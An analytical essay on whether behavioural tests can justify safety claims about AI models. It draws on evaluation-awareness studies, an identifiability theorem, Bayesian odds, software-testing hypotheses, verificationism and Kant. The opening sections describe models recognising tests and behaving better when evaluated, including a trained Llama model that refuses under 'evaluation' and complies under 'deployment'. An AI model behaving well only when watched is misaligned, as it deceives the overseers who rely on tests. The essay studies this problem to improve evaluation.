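There is good evidence that current models can detect the signs of a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

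Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. They treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes the models answer honestly. Their examples of real use also came from public sources, which may not match what any one company's models receive.

Developers have also looked at whether models recognise tests without being asked. In its report on the tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model does not always express it in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the earlier Mythos Preview, reports such awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from that model's main behavioural tests. Anthropic based that figure on the model's internal activations as well as what it wrote.

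The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is weaker. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also suggests a harmless explanation, which is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision was reasonable even without proof that the model was behaving differently,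 because the evaluator could not rule it out.

### When behaviour cannot identify the cause

Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different distributions of data. If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. The "test-good" problem has this form.

A history h is everything that has happened in an interaction so far. M's policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of each next action a, given the history and a signal z. The signal can be anything available to M that is correlated with testing, such as the wording of its instructions. Let E be the test procedure and H_E the finite set of histories that E can produce. Each hypothesis θ about what M has learned implies a policy π_θ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

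- The testers observe M's behaviour only on H_E.
- M's policy may depend on z.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, imply the same policy on H_E for every z that occurs in tests, but different policies on other histories.

It follows that E cannot distinguish θ from θ′ by behaviour alone. To see why, write oᵢ for the i-th thing that M observes and aᵢ for what it then does. The probability of a history of length t is

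P_θ(h_t) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz

The hypothesis appears only in the last factor, and by assumption that factor is the same for θ and θ′ throughout the tests. Every possible set of test results therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so repeating the tests doesn't help distinguish them.

The proof is short because its third assumption, that two such hypotheses exist, is already close to the conclusion. The theorem does not imply that the two are equally probable, and a developer may have good reasons to think θ′ far-fetched. But those reasons must come from something other than the behaviour that E produces. M's internal activations are one possible source, because two models that act alike in every test may still compute their actions differently.

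The signal need not involve anything like awareness. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid with pools of lava. The test layouts always had guard rails, while the layouts in use had them only half the time. An agent that took a risky short cut whenever there were few rails failed in 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test runs, and one that always avoided the lava failed in 0.009 per cent. In use, the first agent failed in 48 per cent of runs and the second in 0.024 per cent.

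There is a more hopeful result too. Suppose that M is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between everything M observes and which of the two it is in. I is zero if the observations reveal nothing and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they reveal everything. M's actions can depend on the difference between test and use only through what M observes. The probability of any kind of action can therefore differ between them by at most

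V ≤ √(2I)

Making tests harder to distinguish from real use thus limits how much worse M could behave in use, whatever it has learned, but a tight limit requires a very small I. To guarantee that M's failure rate in use exceeds its rate in tests by at most 0.001, the developer needs I to be at most 0.0000005. On the transcripts that Li and colleagues used, the best model's score of 0.89 implies that I is at least 0.14.

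An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, shows that a real language model can have a policy like θ′. The experimenter trained it on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation, and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. On new requests it chose the right label every time. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation instructions would have seen it always refuse.

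This shows that a model can learn such a policy. It does not show that models learn one by accident, because the experimenter rewarded exactly this behaviour. The model also produced only harmless labels, and the switch was fragile. When the experimenter reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds. It had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to testing itself, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

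### Two hypotheses and twenty tests

How much a clean record helps depends on how reliably the rival hypothesis predicts it. Suppose that the developer considers two hypotheses about M, "safe everywhere" and "safe only under test", and starts with even odds between them. If M is safe everywhere, it passes every test. If it is safe only under test, it usually recognises a test and passes, but one test in ten looks enough like real use that it fails. The probability that such a model passes 20 independent tests is

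0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

By Bayes's theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, 1/0.12. A clean record therefore raises the odds of "safe everywhere" from even to about 8 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 89 per cent. If M were certain to pass every test under either hypothesis, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

The table gives the odds in favour of "safe everywhere" for other cases:

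| Chance that a model that is safe only under test passes each test | After 20 clean tests | After 200 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 to 1 | 1.4 billion to 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The 1.4 billion figure is not credible. It requires the tests to be independent, but if all 200 contain the same tell-tale phrase, a model that recognises the phrase once will probably recognise it every time. It also requires the developer to know that the chance is 0.9. Suppose instead that, if M is safe only under test, there is an even chance that it recognises every test and an even chance that it passes each with probability 0.9. After 20 clean tests, the odds are then about 1.8 to 1. Further clean tests can never raise the odds above 2 to 1, because a model that recognises every test would pass them all.

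Tests that M can recognise can still provide evidence for the safety claim. If we add a third hypothesis, "unsafe everywhere", under which M would almost certainly fail at least one of the tests, we can give each of the three a probability of one third. A clean record then nearly eliminates the new hypothesis, even if M recognises every test. It raises the probability of "safe everywhere" from a third to about a half, and raises the probability of "safe only under test" by exactly the same amount.

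Even if M often could not tell tests from real use, it could pass nearly every test by misbehaving only when it was almost sure that nobody was testing it. It would also miss many chances to misbehave, which could somewhat reassure a developer worried about frequent small harms, but not one worried about a single catastrophe.

### Stating the link openly

Software engineers have long had to draw conclusions about all inputs from tests of a few. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, propose that testers write down the assumptions that allow them to do so. For a program P, a specification SP, a set of tests T and a set of hypotheses H, they want the following to hold:

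H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness(P, SP)

If P passes every test in T but is still incorrect, at least one hypothesis in H is false. Bernot and colleagues observe that testers usually leave H unstated, and recommend choosing the hypotheses before the tests. In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel calls these hypotheses "selection hypotheses" because they justify selecting a finite set of tests from all possible ones.

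A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that if a property holds for one value of a variable, it holds for every value. A regularity hypothesis of level k is the assumption that if a property holds for every case up to complexity k, it holds for cases of any complexity. For example, suppose a program inserts a number into a sorted list. Under a regularity hypothesis of level 3, the tester can stop at lists that already contain two numbers. Under a uniformity hypothesis, the tester can try one number for each position in the list instead of every number that could go there.

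Assuming uniformity across all inputs is too strong, because the program should treat a number that belongs at the front of the list differently from one that belongs further along. Bernot and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into such cases and assume uniformity only within each. In general, stronger hypotheses require fewer tests. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to run every possible test, while one who assumes that the program is correct runs none.

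They also describe a bug that the usual tests would miss because of how testers inspect the program. A stack is a store in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. A tester examines its contents by reading the top item, removing it, reading the next one, and so on. The faulty program keeps a hidden count and gives a wrong answer only if the user has added exactly one item since last removing one. The tester's inspection only removes items, so it never triggers the fault. Someone who read the code would find it.

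The developer of M and N could state its own hypotheses in the same way. One is uniformity over wording, meaning that if M refuses a dangerous request worded one way, it refuses that request however it is worded. Another is uniformity between testing and use, which evaluation awareness would violate. The claim about N also needs the regularity hypothesis that if a model behaves well on every task of up to an hour, it will behave well on tasks of any length.

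Writing these hypotheses down lets a critic attack each one separately, though it does not make them true. Regularity is plausible for the list program because the program handles a long list by repeating the steps it uses for a short one. To defend the same hypothesis for N, the developer would need to explain how a model's behaviour over several days arises from its behaviour over an hour, and why that explanation still holds after the change from M to N.

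## Does the demand for verification pass its own test?

A critic could reject every hypothesis on the developer's list as untested, but the critic's rule, that we should accept only what tests have established, is itself untested. The logical empiricists met the same difficulty in the 1930s, when other philosophers asked whether experience could verify their verification criterion of meaning. The critic's rule is about evidence rather than meaning, but its defenders can use most of the replies that philosophers developed for the criterion.

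### Strong and weak verification

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer made the criterion famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He had visited the Vienna Circle, the discussion group around Moritz Schlick that produced much of logical empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* warns that Ayer's version was at best where some members started, and that others had rejected it by 1932. His version is still convenient to examine because he tried to state it exactly.

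Ayer wanted to exclude metaphysics, meaning claims about a reality beyond all possible experience. The stock example is "the Absolute is lazy", "the Absolute" being some philosophers' name for ultimate reality. He required only that a sentence be verifiable in principle. In 1936 no rocket could reach the far side of the Moon, but anyone could describe the observations that would show whether there were mountains there.

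In its strong form, the criterion requires that some finite set of observations could conclusively establish a sentence. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of course notes, gives counterexamples to this form and two variants. The strong form excludes universal claims such as "arsenic is poisonous". Requiring conclusive refutation instead would admit them but exclude "there is at least one red swan". Allowing either conclusive proof or conclusive refutation still excludes "for every question, there is an answer". It also excludes the earlier claim that M eventually obeys every command to stop. We understand all these sentences, so the strong form is wrong.

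Ayer therefore settled on a weak form, which requires only that some observation would be relevant to whether the sentence is true. In the 1936 edition, a sentence S passes if S and some further premises P entail an observation sentence that P alone does not. For example, "every liquid has a boiling point" and "this is a liquid" together entail "this has a boiling point", which does not follow from "this is a liquid" alone.

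### Ingarden's charge

In 1934, two years before Ayer's book, the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden attacked the criterion at the International Congress of Philosophy in Prague. Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, two leading members of the Vienna Circle, were there and gave short replies. Woleński (1990), in *The verifiability principle*, calls Ingarden's talk the first serious attack on the criterion. The charge goes as follows:

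1. Every meaningful sentence is either analytic or verifiable.
2. Sentence 1 is not analytic.
3. Sentence 1 is not verifiable.
4. Therefore, if sentence 1 is true, it is meaningless.

A meaningless sentence cannot be true, so sentence 1 is not true. Sentence 2 is plausible because people who deny the criterion do not contradict themselves, as they would if they denied that bachelors are unmarried. Sentence 3 is plausible because it is hard to say what evidence anyone would look for.

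A defender could make the criterion testable by treating it as a report of how people use the word "meaning", but that report looks false. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, remarks in *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024) that ordinary speakers understand more from talk of life spirits than from a grunt.

Ingarden also argued that we have to know what a sentence means before we can work out what would verify it, so its meaning cannot come from the method of verification. This argument would count against the criterion even if the criterion passed its own test. Pelletier and Linsky (2018), in *Verification*, trace the argument's later history back to the same talk.

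Similar complaints about empiricism are older. *Verificationism and Self-Refutation* (Melogno, 2014) begins with the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who wrote in the nineteenth century that anyone ready to prove metaphysics impossible is "a brother metaphysician with a rival theory of first principles". In 1940 Bertrand Russell argued that if all knowledge of the world depends on experience, nobody can know that it does, because no experience could show this. He allowed that empiricism might still be true. His argument is the more relevant one for the tests-only standard because it is about what we are entitled to accept, not what has meaning.

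### A criterion that excludes nothing

A criterion of meaning also has to admit the sentences of science and exclude those of metaphysics. Ayer's 1936 definition fails to exclude metaphysics because it puts no limit on the premises that can be added to a sentence to derive an observation. As the philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out, we can combine "the Absolute is lazy" with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". "This is red" follows from the two together but not from the premise alone. The same method works for any sentence.

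In the 1946 edition Ayer restricted the premises. He counted a sentence as directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence or entails a new observation sentence when combined with other observation sentences. He counted a sentence as indirectly verifiable if it entails a new observation sentence when combined with premises that are each analytic, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

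The American logician Alonzo Church showed in a 1949 review that this does not work either. Take three observation sentences p, q and r, none of which entails another. For any sentence S, however nonsensical, form the sentence

C = (not-p and q) or (r and not-S)

- C and p together entail r, because p rules out the first half of C. Since p alone does not entail r, C is directly verifiable.
- C and S together entail q, because S rules out the second half. If C alone does not entail q, then S is indirectly verifiable.
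- If C alone does entail q, then "r and not-S" must entail q. Since r alone does not, not-S is directly verifiable.

Therefore, either S or its negation passes. A sentence has meaning if its negation does, so every sentence has meaning under Ayer's revised criterion.

Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist, reviewed the successive versions of the criterion in 1950 and found that they either excluded parts of science or admitted nonsense. One of his examples is "this is red and the Absolute is lazy". It passes because it entails "this is red", but a conjunction has a truth value only if both its parts do. Carnap tried again in 1956 with a criterion for the theoretical terms of specially constructed languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think this failed too, although some argue that refinements would make it work.

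These failures are separate from the one Ingarden found. If every sentence passes Ayer's revised criterion, then so does the criterion itself. Church's result therefore removes Ingarden's objection, but only by making the criterion useless. Even a criterion that sorted all the sentences of science and metaphysics correctly might not pass its own test.

### Proposals and levels of language

Carnap answered the charge that the verification criterion fails its own test by treating the criterion as a proposal rather than an assertion. Norton's *Principles of Empiricism* (2025) quotes a paper of 1936–37 in which Carnap prefers to put the principle of empiricism "in the form of a proposal or requirement". As empiricists, he says, we require the language of science to exclude sentences that have no connection with possible observations. A proposal is neither true nor false, so it doesn't need to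 be analytic or verifiable. Norton still goes on to call the verifiability principle self-defeating, which is a fair objection to people who asserted the principle but doesn't apply to the proposal he quotes.

Carnap's reply works, but he concedes a lot by making it. A metaphysician can reject the proposal, and Carnap can then say only that "the Absolute is lazy" has no place in the language he recommends for science. He also needs a reason to recommend that language. If the reason is that scientists who use it settle their disputes more easily, that is a factual claim, which evidence could support or undermine.

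A related reply is that the criterion belongs to a metalanguage, which is a language for talking about another language. A rule of French grammar, for example, can be written in English, and then it doesn't have to follow French grammar itself. In the same way, a criterion for the sentences of a language Lₙ belongs to its metalanguage Lₙ₊₁. Sentence 1 is such a criterion, so it does not apply to itself and Ingarden's argument fails. Melogno thinks the best-known recent versions of the charge, by Hilary Putnam and Bas van Fraassen, overlook this possibility.

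This removes the contradiction, but it would do the same for almost any rule. By the same reasoning, someone could declare in English, without contradiction, that only Latin sentences have meaning. Ayer also seems to have meant his claim to cover every statement of fact in any language, and a claim that general is harder to exempt from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether Schlick, who did not treat the criterion as a proposal, can avoid this objection.

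### Choosing a principle for its results

Karl Popper avoided the problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) by using falsifiability to test whether a statement belongs to science, not whether it has meaning. He called his criterion a proposal for a convention, which people should judge by its consequences for scientific practice. The criterion is not itself a scientific statement, but this does not undermine it, because Popper never said that unscientific statements are meaningless. Norton objects that labels like "scientific" are too easy to obtain. Supporters of a dubious theory can think up a far-fetched way to refute it and then call it science, although hardly any evidence supports it.

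Herbert Feigl, a former student of Schlick's, gave this kind of reply a general form in 1950. He distinguished two ways to justify a principle. We validate it by deriving it from a more general principle, as a nurse might justify a dose by citing the hospital's rules. We vindicate it by showing that adopting it serves some purpose, as the hospital might defend its rules because they prevent overdoses. Validation has to stop at the most basic principles, because there is nothing more general to derive them from. Being impossible to validate is therefore no objection to a basic principle, and we can still ask what adopting it would achieve. However, a vindication gives people no reason to adopt a principle unless they share the purpose it serves.

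The best-known attempt at a vindication is by the logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he defended induction without claiming that it will succeed. Suppose that m of the first n trials end in failure. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate the long-run failure rate as m/n and update the estimate as more trials come in. If m/n approaches a limit p, then by the definition of a limit, for any margin ε, the estimate eventually comes within ε of p and stays there. If there is no limit, no method can find one. The rule therefore finds the long-run rate if any method can, and we lose nothing by using it.

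But the same defence works for other rules. An estimate of m/n + 300/n also approaches p, because 300/n shrinks towards zero. After 3,000 clean trials, Reichenbach's rule gives a failure rate of zero and this one gives 10 per cent. Reichenbach preferred m/n because it is simpler, but his argument about limits does not favour it. The argument also sets no deadline for the estimate to become accurate. That matters a great deal to a developer whose first mistake could be a catastrophe, though it may not matter to someone who can keep correcting mistakes.

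### Empiricism as a stance

Bas van Fraassen, in *Against Transcendental Empiricism*, argues that empiricism cannot be a doctrine. His example is the thesis that experience is our only source of information about the world. Empiricists admire science because scientists may dispute any factual claim without ceasing to be scientific. If the thesis is a factual claim, people may dispute it too and still be rational by the empiricist's own standard, so the empiricist can't use it to rule out metaphysics.

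His other argument is that nobody could test the thesis fairly. Researchers might study many people and topics and find that everyone who knows about a topic learned about it from experience. But as good scientists, they would have accepted only observational data, so their method could not have shown whether they had any other source of information themselves. Evidence against the thesis would be just as hard to get. If a man came out of a sensory deprivation tank with accurate new opinions about elephants, someone would have to look at elephants to confirm them, and the empiricist could then say that the information came from looking.

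Van Fraassen concludes that being an empiricist means taking a stance, a set of attitudes and commitments such as admiration for science and distrust of explanations that appeal to unobserved entities. A stance may involve beliefs, but it is not itself true or false, so it cannot be self-refuting.

Bozzo (2016), in *On What Empiricism Cannot Be*, objects that the argument about disagreement assumes its conclusion. The argument requires empiricists to treat claims that conflict with their thesis as inadmissible, but they could treat those claims as false instead. Scientists, for example, can regard the claims of scientology as open to investigation and still think them probably wrong. Bozzo's objection seems right, but it does not address van Fraassen's argument about testing, and Bozzo does not claim to have answered every charge of self-refutation.

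Stances are hard to criticise. If a regulator has a cautious stance and a developer a bold one, neither has made a factual mistake just by having it. Bozzo mentions that the philosophers Peter Lipton and Paul Teller describe stances as epistemic policies, meaning policies for forming beliefs. People can compare policies by their results, but this is Feigl's vindication again, and it requires them to agree on which results they want.

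### Norton's small-e empiricism

In *small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) keeps the doctrine but makes it less demanding. He distinguishes two ideas that philosophers often combine. The first is that we can learn contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise, only from experience. The second is that we can learn nothing from experience beyond its own content, so a theory is just a useful device for connecting one experience with another. Norton calls the combination "Big-E Empiricism" and names van Fraassen as its most influential recent defender. His "small-e" version keeps only the first idea.

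Norton takes experience to be a continuous physical process that connects us with the thing we are studying, and it includes the readings of instruments. In the 1920s the astronomer Edwin Hubble had measurements of the light from some galaxies showing that they were moving away. Norton holds that these measurements also supported the conclusion that other galaxies, which nobody had measured, were moving away. The support was fallible, but it was support for the truth of that conclusion.

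This form of empiricism can meet its own standard because it asks only for inductive support, not proof. Norton argues that people have tried other routes to facts about the world for thousands of years, including revelation and pure mathematical insight, and that these have only endorsed what observation had already shown. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the orbits of the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids between six spheres, but astronomers later found more planets. In 1933 Albert Einstein declared that pure thought could grasp reality, then spent over twenty years searching unsuccessfully for a unified field theory.

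Van Fraassen would presumably reply that Norton has used observation to decide whether observation is better than its rivals. But most advocates of those rivals also accept observation as a test. Kepler wanted his solids to fit the observed orbits, so when they didn't, he failed by his own standard as well as Norton's. Norton's evidence therefore has some force against anyone who accepts observation where it is available, though it could not persuade someone who rejects observation altogether.

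Norton says that small-e empiricism has a "self-supporting character", since we learn from experience how light and instruments work, and this knowledge in turn explains why we can trust experience. He thinks this mutual support is strong enough to make a mature science secure. He also thinks Hume's problem does not arise for him, because he justifies each induction by particular facts and not by a general rule. A sceptic can still ask what supports those facts, and the answer will be further inductions. But this difficulty applies to all knowledge, and a regulator does not have to solve it before asking for evidence about N.

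### The tests-only standard, premise by premise

Woleński suggests that Ingarden's kind of analysis extends to other principles about how to conduct inquiry. Applied to the tests-only standard, it would go like this:

1. People may rely on a safety claim only if empirical checks have established it.
2. The tests-only standard is a safety claim.
3. Empirical checks have not established the tests-only standard.
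4. Therefore people may not rely on the tests-only standard.

Sentence 1 is the standard itself, and sentence 3 is true. Sentence 2 is false, because the standard is not a claim that some system will cause no harm. The verification criterion was open to Ingarden's charge because Ayer applied that criterion to every non-analytic sentence. The tests-only standard covers only claims that a system will cause no harm, so it does not apply to itself.

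Ingarden's and Church's objections to the criterion also do not refute the standard, because the standard does not treat untested claims as meaningless, just as a court that refuses to hear second-hand testimony does not consider it meaningless.

The standard runs into trouble when someone asks why people should follow it. One possible answer is that nobody may rely on a statement about the world unless observation has established it. But observation has not established that principle, which is close to the one Russell attacked. Another answer is that following the standard keeps people safe, which means something like "a regulator who licenses only tested systems will not license one that causes a catastrophe". If we count the licensing procedure as a system, that is a safety claim. It covers products that nobody has submitted yet, so no finite number of past licences could establish it.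 The standard is therefore consistent, but a regulator who accepts it cannot rely on the most natural reason for it.

Berlin's objection also has a counterpart here. A standard that lets the developer add any premise, such as "if M passed its tests, N is safe", excludes nothing. If the standard allows no added premises, the developer can claim hardly more than what it saw in the tests. The regulator, like Ayer in 1946, therefore has to say which premises are allowed. If it allows only premises that checks have established, the developer can't use the one linking M to N.

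### Four defences of the standard

The regulator could borrow Carnap's reply and say that the standard is an instruction, so there is nothing in it to test. This answers any charge of self-refutation, but the same reply would work for the instruction "rely on whatever the developer sincerely believes." The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar norm that includes a reason. Under this norm, people who want their reasoning to be responsible to evidence should avoid statements that experience can neither confirm nor disconfirm, however indirectly. This is much weaker than the tests-only standard, since results from M might indirectly confirm a claim about N.

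A defence in Feigl's style would say that the standard serves the goal of preventing harm. Suppose that relying on a safety claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, and that not relying on it brings neither. If the claim has probability p, relying on it has a positive expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

p > L / (B + L)

If the loss would be 999 times as large as the benefit, p must be above 0.999. This threshold is strict, but it doesn't depend on how p was estimated. Knowledge of how M works can also raise p, as in the earlier case of passwords that M has no access to. Preventing harm therefore supports a high threshold when the stakes are high, but it supports a tests-only standard only if claims can't meet that threshold without direct tests.

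A better argument from the same goal is that a blunt rule is harder to abuse. A developer who wants to sell N has a strong incentive to find some linking premise convincing, and a regulator who refuses all such premises does not have to argue about them. This may well justify a strict rule in some industries, depending on how often regulators would be misled without the rule compared with how often it would block something safe and useful. Observation can help answer that question but is unlikely to settle it for systems that do not exist yet.

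Someone might instead defend the standard by its track record, saying that industries that insisted on tests have had fewer disasters. Even if this is true, the argument is circular. It uses past products to predict how the standard will do with future ones, which requires a premise linking the two, and the standard forbids relying on any claim that needs such a premise. Norton can appeal to a track record without this problem because he never asked for more than inductive support. His examples also favour a different rule, since Hubble's conclusion about unmeasured galaxies went well beyond what he had checked. Such inferences can also fail. Newton's mechanics had enormous support but turned out to be wrong at speeds close to that of light. That is a reason to be careful outside the tested range, but physicists would have learned very little if they had never gone beyond it.

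The remaining option is to weaken the standard so that checks need only support a safety claim, not establish it. A regulator can then defend the standard by its track record without violating it. But if "support" means only that the evidence raises the probability of the claim, the weakened standard is far too easy to meet. Suppose that "M is safe" and "N is safe" are independent and each has a probability of one half. The probability that both models are safe is then a quarter, and it rises to a half if tests establish that M is safe. The developer could truthfully report that its tests support the claim that both models are safe, although they provide no evidence about N. Hempel's sentence about the lazy Absolute illustrates the same problem for a standard based on entailment.

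To avoid this, the regulator has to ask for enough support for the claim about N itself. People could then rely on a safety claim only if empirical evidence makes it probable enough for what is at stake. Any linking premise in the argument would also need its own empirical support. This rule is consistent and serves the goal of preventing harm, and anyone who already accepts inductive evidence can defend it by its results. It also avoids the earlier conflict between three claims about untested systems, because it drops the first claim, that we may rely only on what checks have established.

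Claims about untested systems can meet the surviving version of the demand, as Norton's favourite example shows. In 1903 Marie Curie drew a general conclusion about the crystals of radium chloride from only a few of them, when hardly anyone had ever seen the substance. She relied on a principle named after the mineralogist René Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance generally has its own characteristic form. Chemists had spent much of the nineteenth century gathering evidence about this principle from other substances, and that evidence allowed her to treat her few crystals as representative of the rest.

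To argue from M to N in this way, the developer would need a similar principle, perhaps that a certain training method keeps models honest as they become more capable. Nobody could test this on N in advance, but results from many other pairs of models would be evidence for or against it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, so any such principle will probably need careful limits. If the developer has no evidence for a principle that covers N, the rule still forbids relying on the claim that N is safe.

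## Kant on the unity that testing presupposes

Marie Curie could generalise from a few crystals of radium chloride because chemists had gathered evidence for Haüy's principle from other substances. To apply that evidence, she needed the further linking premise that radium chloride resembled those substances in the relevant way. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) offered a different kind of support, arguing that anyone who tests anything presupposes that nature forms an ordered whole, in which what we learn about some things bears on others.

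The argument comes in an appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) in which Kant mostly attacks metaphysics. The argument is difficult, and commentators still disagree about whether it is consistent.

### Understanding, reason and ideas

Kant distinguishes three abilities that we use to know things. We receive impressions through the senses. We use the understanding to bring these impressions under concepts and rules, as when we judge that a lump of metal is gold. We use reason to connect our judgements with more general ones by inference. For example, Caius is mortal because he is human, and humans are mortal because they are animals. We therefore apply reason to what the understanding produces, and never directly to objects.

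Every such explanation can itself be explained, so we form the thought of a complete series of explanations. Kant calls such a concept an "idea", and no possible experience could present us with its object. His main examples are the soul, the world as a whole and God. In most of the Dialectic he argues that metaphysicians mistakenly treated these ideas as objects they could know.

In the Appendix, Kant asks what ideas are good for, including the idea of a complete system of knowledge in which every concept and law has its place. He compares this idea to the point behind a mirror from which reflected light seems to come. Nothing is there, but the illusion lets us see what is behind our backs. In the same way, scientists can work as if all their laws converged on a single point, though they will never reach it. He also mentions pure water, which nobody has ever found, but chemists still need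 the concept to work out what the water in a mixture contributes.

### Arguing from some cases to all

Sometimes we already know a general rule and only have to apply it. Kant is more interested in what he calls the hypothetical use of reason, where we are certain of the particular cases but not of the rule:

1. Take the cases we know and a rule that might explain them.
2. Check whether each case follows from the rule.
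3. If every case we can cite follows, infer that the rule holds universally.
4. From the rule, infer what happens in cases we have not observed.

A developer who argues from M's test results to its behaviour in ordinary use is reasoning in this way. Kant calls such reasoning regulative and denies that it proves the rule, because nobody can know all the rule's possible consequences. A regulative principle directs inquiry, whereas a constitutive principle states what objects of experience must be like. For Kant, "Every event has a cause" is constitutive, because we could not experience something as an event without it. "Look for a common cause of similar events" is regulative. It can be good or bad advice, but failing to find a common cause does not make it false.

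Kant adds that the test of whether a rule is true is systematic unity, the connection of our concepts and laws into one whole, so we should trust a rule more if it fits with the other rules we have. This partly answers Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Mineralogists explain a crystal's colour by its composition, and no known law makes the colour depend on when the crystal was first examined, so "all emeralds are green" fits what they know better than "all emeralds are grue" does. However, someone could rewrite all of mineralogy in grue-like terms, and the result would be just as unified in its own vocabulary. A rule's fit with a system therefore supports the rule only if we already have some reason to prefer that system.

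### Homogeneity, specification and continuity

Kant breaks the search for unity into three principles. One of them, homogeneity, is to look for what different things have in common, and it includes the old maxim that we should not multiply principles without need. Chemists of his time had sorted all salts into acids and alkalis, and suspected that even these were varieties of one underlying material. Kant thought psychologists should similarly ask whether memory and wit are really imagination combined with consciousness.

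Kant's principle of specification is that we should look for differences within every kind. Chemists had found that absorbent earths, which they might have taken for a single substance, include both chalk and muriatic earth. Kant thinks they could discover this only because they already presumed that nature contained hidden differences.

The principle of continuity, which combines the other two, requires us to look for intermediate cases, so that we pass from one kind to another by small steps. Kant admits that nature never fully satisfies this principle, because actual species have gaps between them. The principle also gives no criterion for how far to look for intermediates.

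The first two principles guide inquiry in opposite directions, and Kant believed that many scientific disputes arose from this. Some of his contemporaries held that nations and families have distinct hereditary characters, while others attributed all such differences to circumstances. He thought each side had adopted one of the principles and mistaken it for insight into human nature.

People can argue about AI models in the same way. A developer may say that M and N will behave alike because both are language models with similar training. A critic may reply that a model working alone for days is a different kind of system. The developer has given a reason to look for similarities and the critic a reason to look for differences, but neither has yet provided evidence about N.

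### From seeking unity to presupposing it

So far the principles are only advice about how to organise what we know, and Kant calls them "logical" in this form. He then claims that they make sense only if we also accept a "transcendental" principle, one about the conditions that make knowledge possible. This is the principle that nature itself has the unity we are looking for.

Kant's first argument is that it would be absurd to treat the variety in nature as a disguised unity while admitting there may be no unity to find. This argument is weak, because people often search for things that may not be there. Someone can look for their keys in the kitchen without believing they are there.

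The second argument is more important. In Norman Kemp Smith's standard translation, Kant reasons as follows:

1. Without the law that requires us to seek unity, we would have no reason at all.
2. Without reason, there would be "no coherent employment of the understanding".
3. Without that, there would be "no sufficient criterion of empirical truth".
4. We must therefore presuppose that the systematic unity of nature is objectively valid and necessary.

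The newer Cambridge translation has "mark" where Kemp Smith has "criterion". The German word is *Merkmal*, a feature by which we recognise something, so Kant is asking how we could recognise that a statement about the world is true.

The first two steps follow fairly easily from what he means by reason. He does not explain the third, but an example makes it plausible. Suppose a thermometer in boiling water reads 60 °C. The water may be boiling at low pressure, or the thermometer may be broken. To decide which, we use laws about pressure, liquids and glass, which we learned from other cases. If no observation had any bearing on any other, we could never distinguish a discovery from a mistake. Likewise, an AI tester who reads in a log that M refused a request relies on the logging software to work as it did before.

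Kant also denies that we could have learned from observation that nature is unified, since we need to assume this unity to judge our observations. He supports this by imagining a world in which things differ so much that even the sharpest mind could find no similarity between them. Nobody in such a world could form a general concept, so nobody could have an understanding or, he says, any experience.

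This second argument counts against anyone who accepts test results but rejects every linking premise on principle, because they need such premises even to say what the tests showed. But it does not follow that they must accept the particular premise that connects M with N.

### Planets and comets

Kant's best example of the three principles working together comes from astronomy. Suppose rough observations lead us to think the planets move in circles, and better ones reveal small deviations. We look for a law that changes a circle by small steps into the paths we observe, rather than a separate rule for each planet, and arrive at the ellipse. Comets deviate further, so we try the parabola, which resembles a very long ellipse. Having connected these shapes, we look for a single cause and find gravitation.

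In modern notation, one formula covers every case. Let q be a body's smallest distance from the Sun, θ its angle from that nearest point as seen from the Sun, and r its distance at that angle. Then

r = q(1 + e) / (1 + e cos θ)

The eccentricity, e, determines the orbit's shape. The orbit is a circle if e is 0, an ellipse if e is between 0 and 1, a parabola if e is 1, and a hyperbola if e is greater than 1. Increasing e gradually from 0 takes the orbit through all four shapes, which is the kind of transition we should look for according to the principle of continuity.

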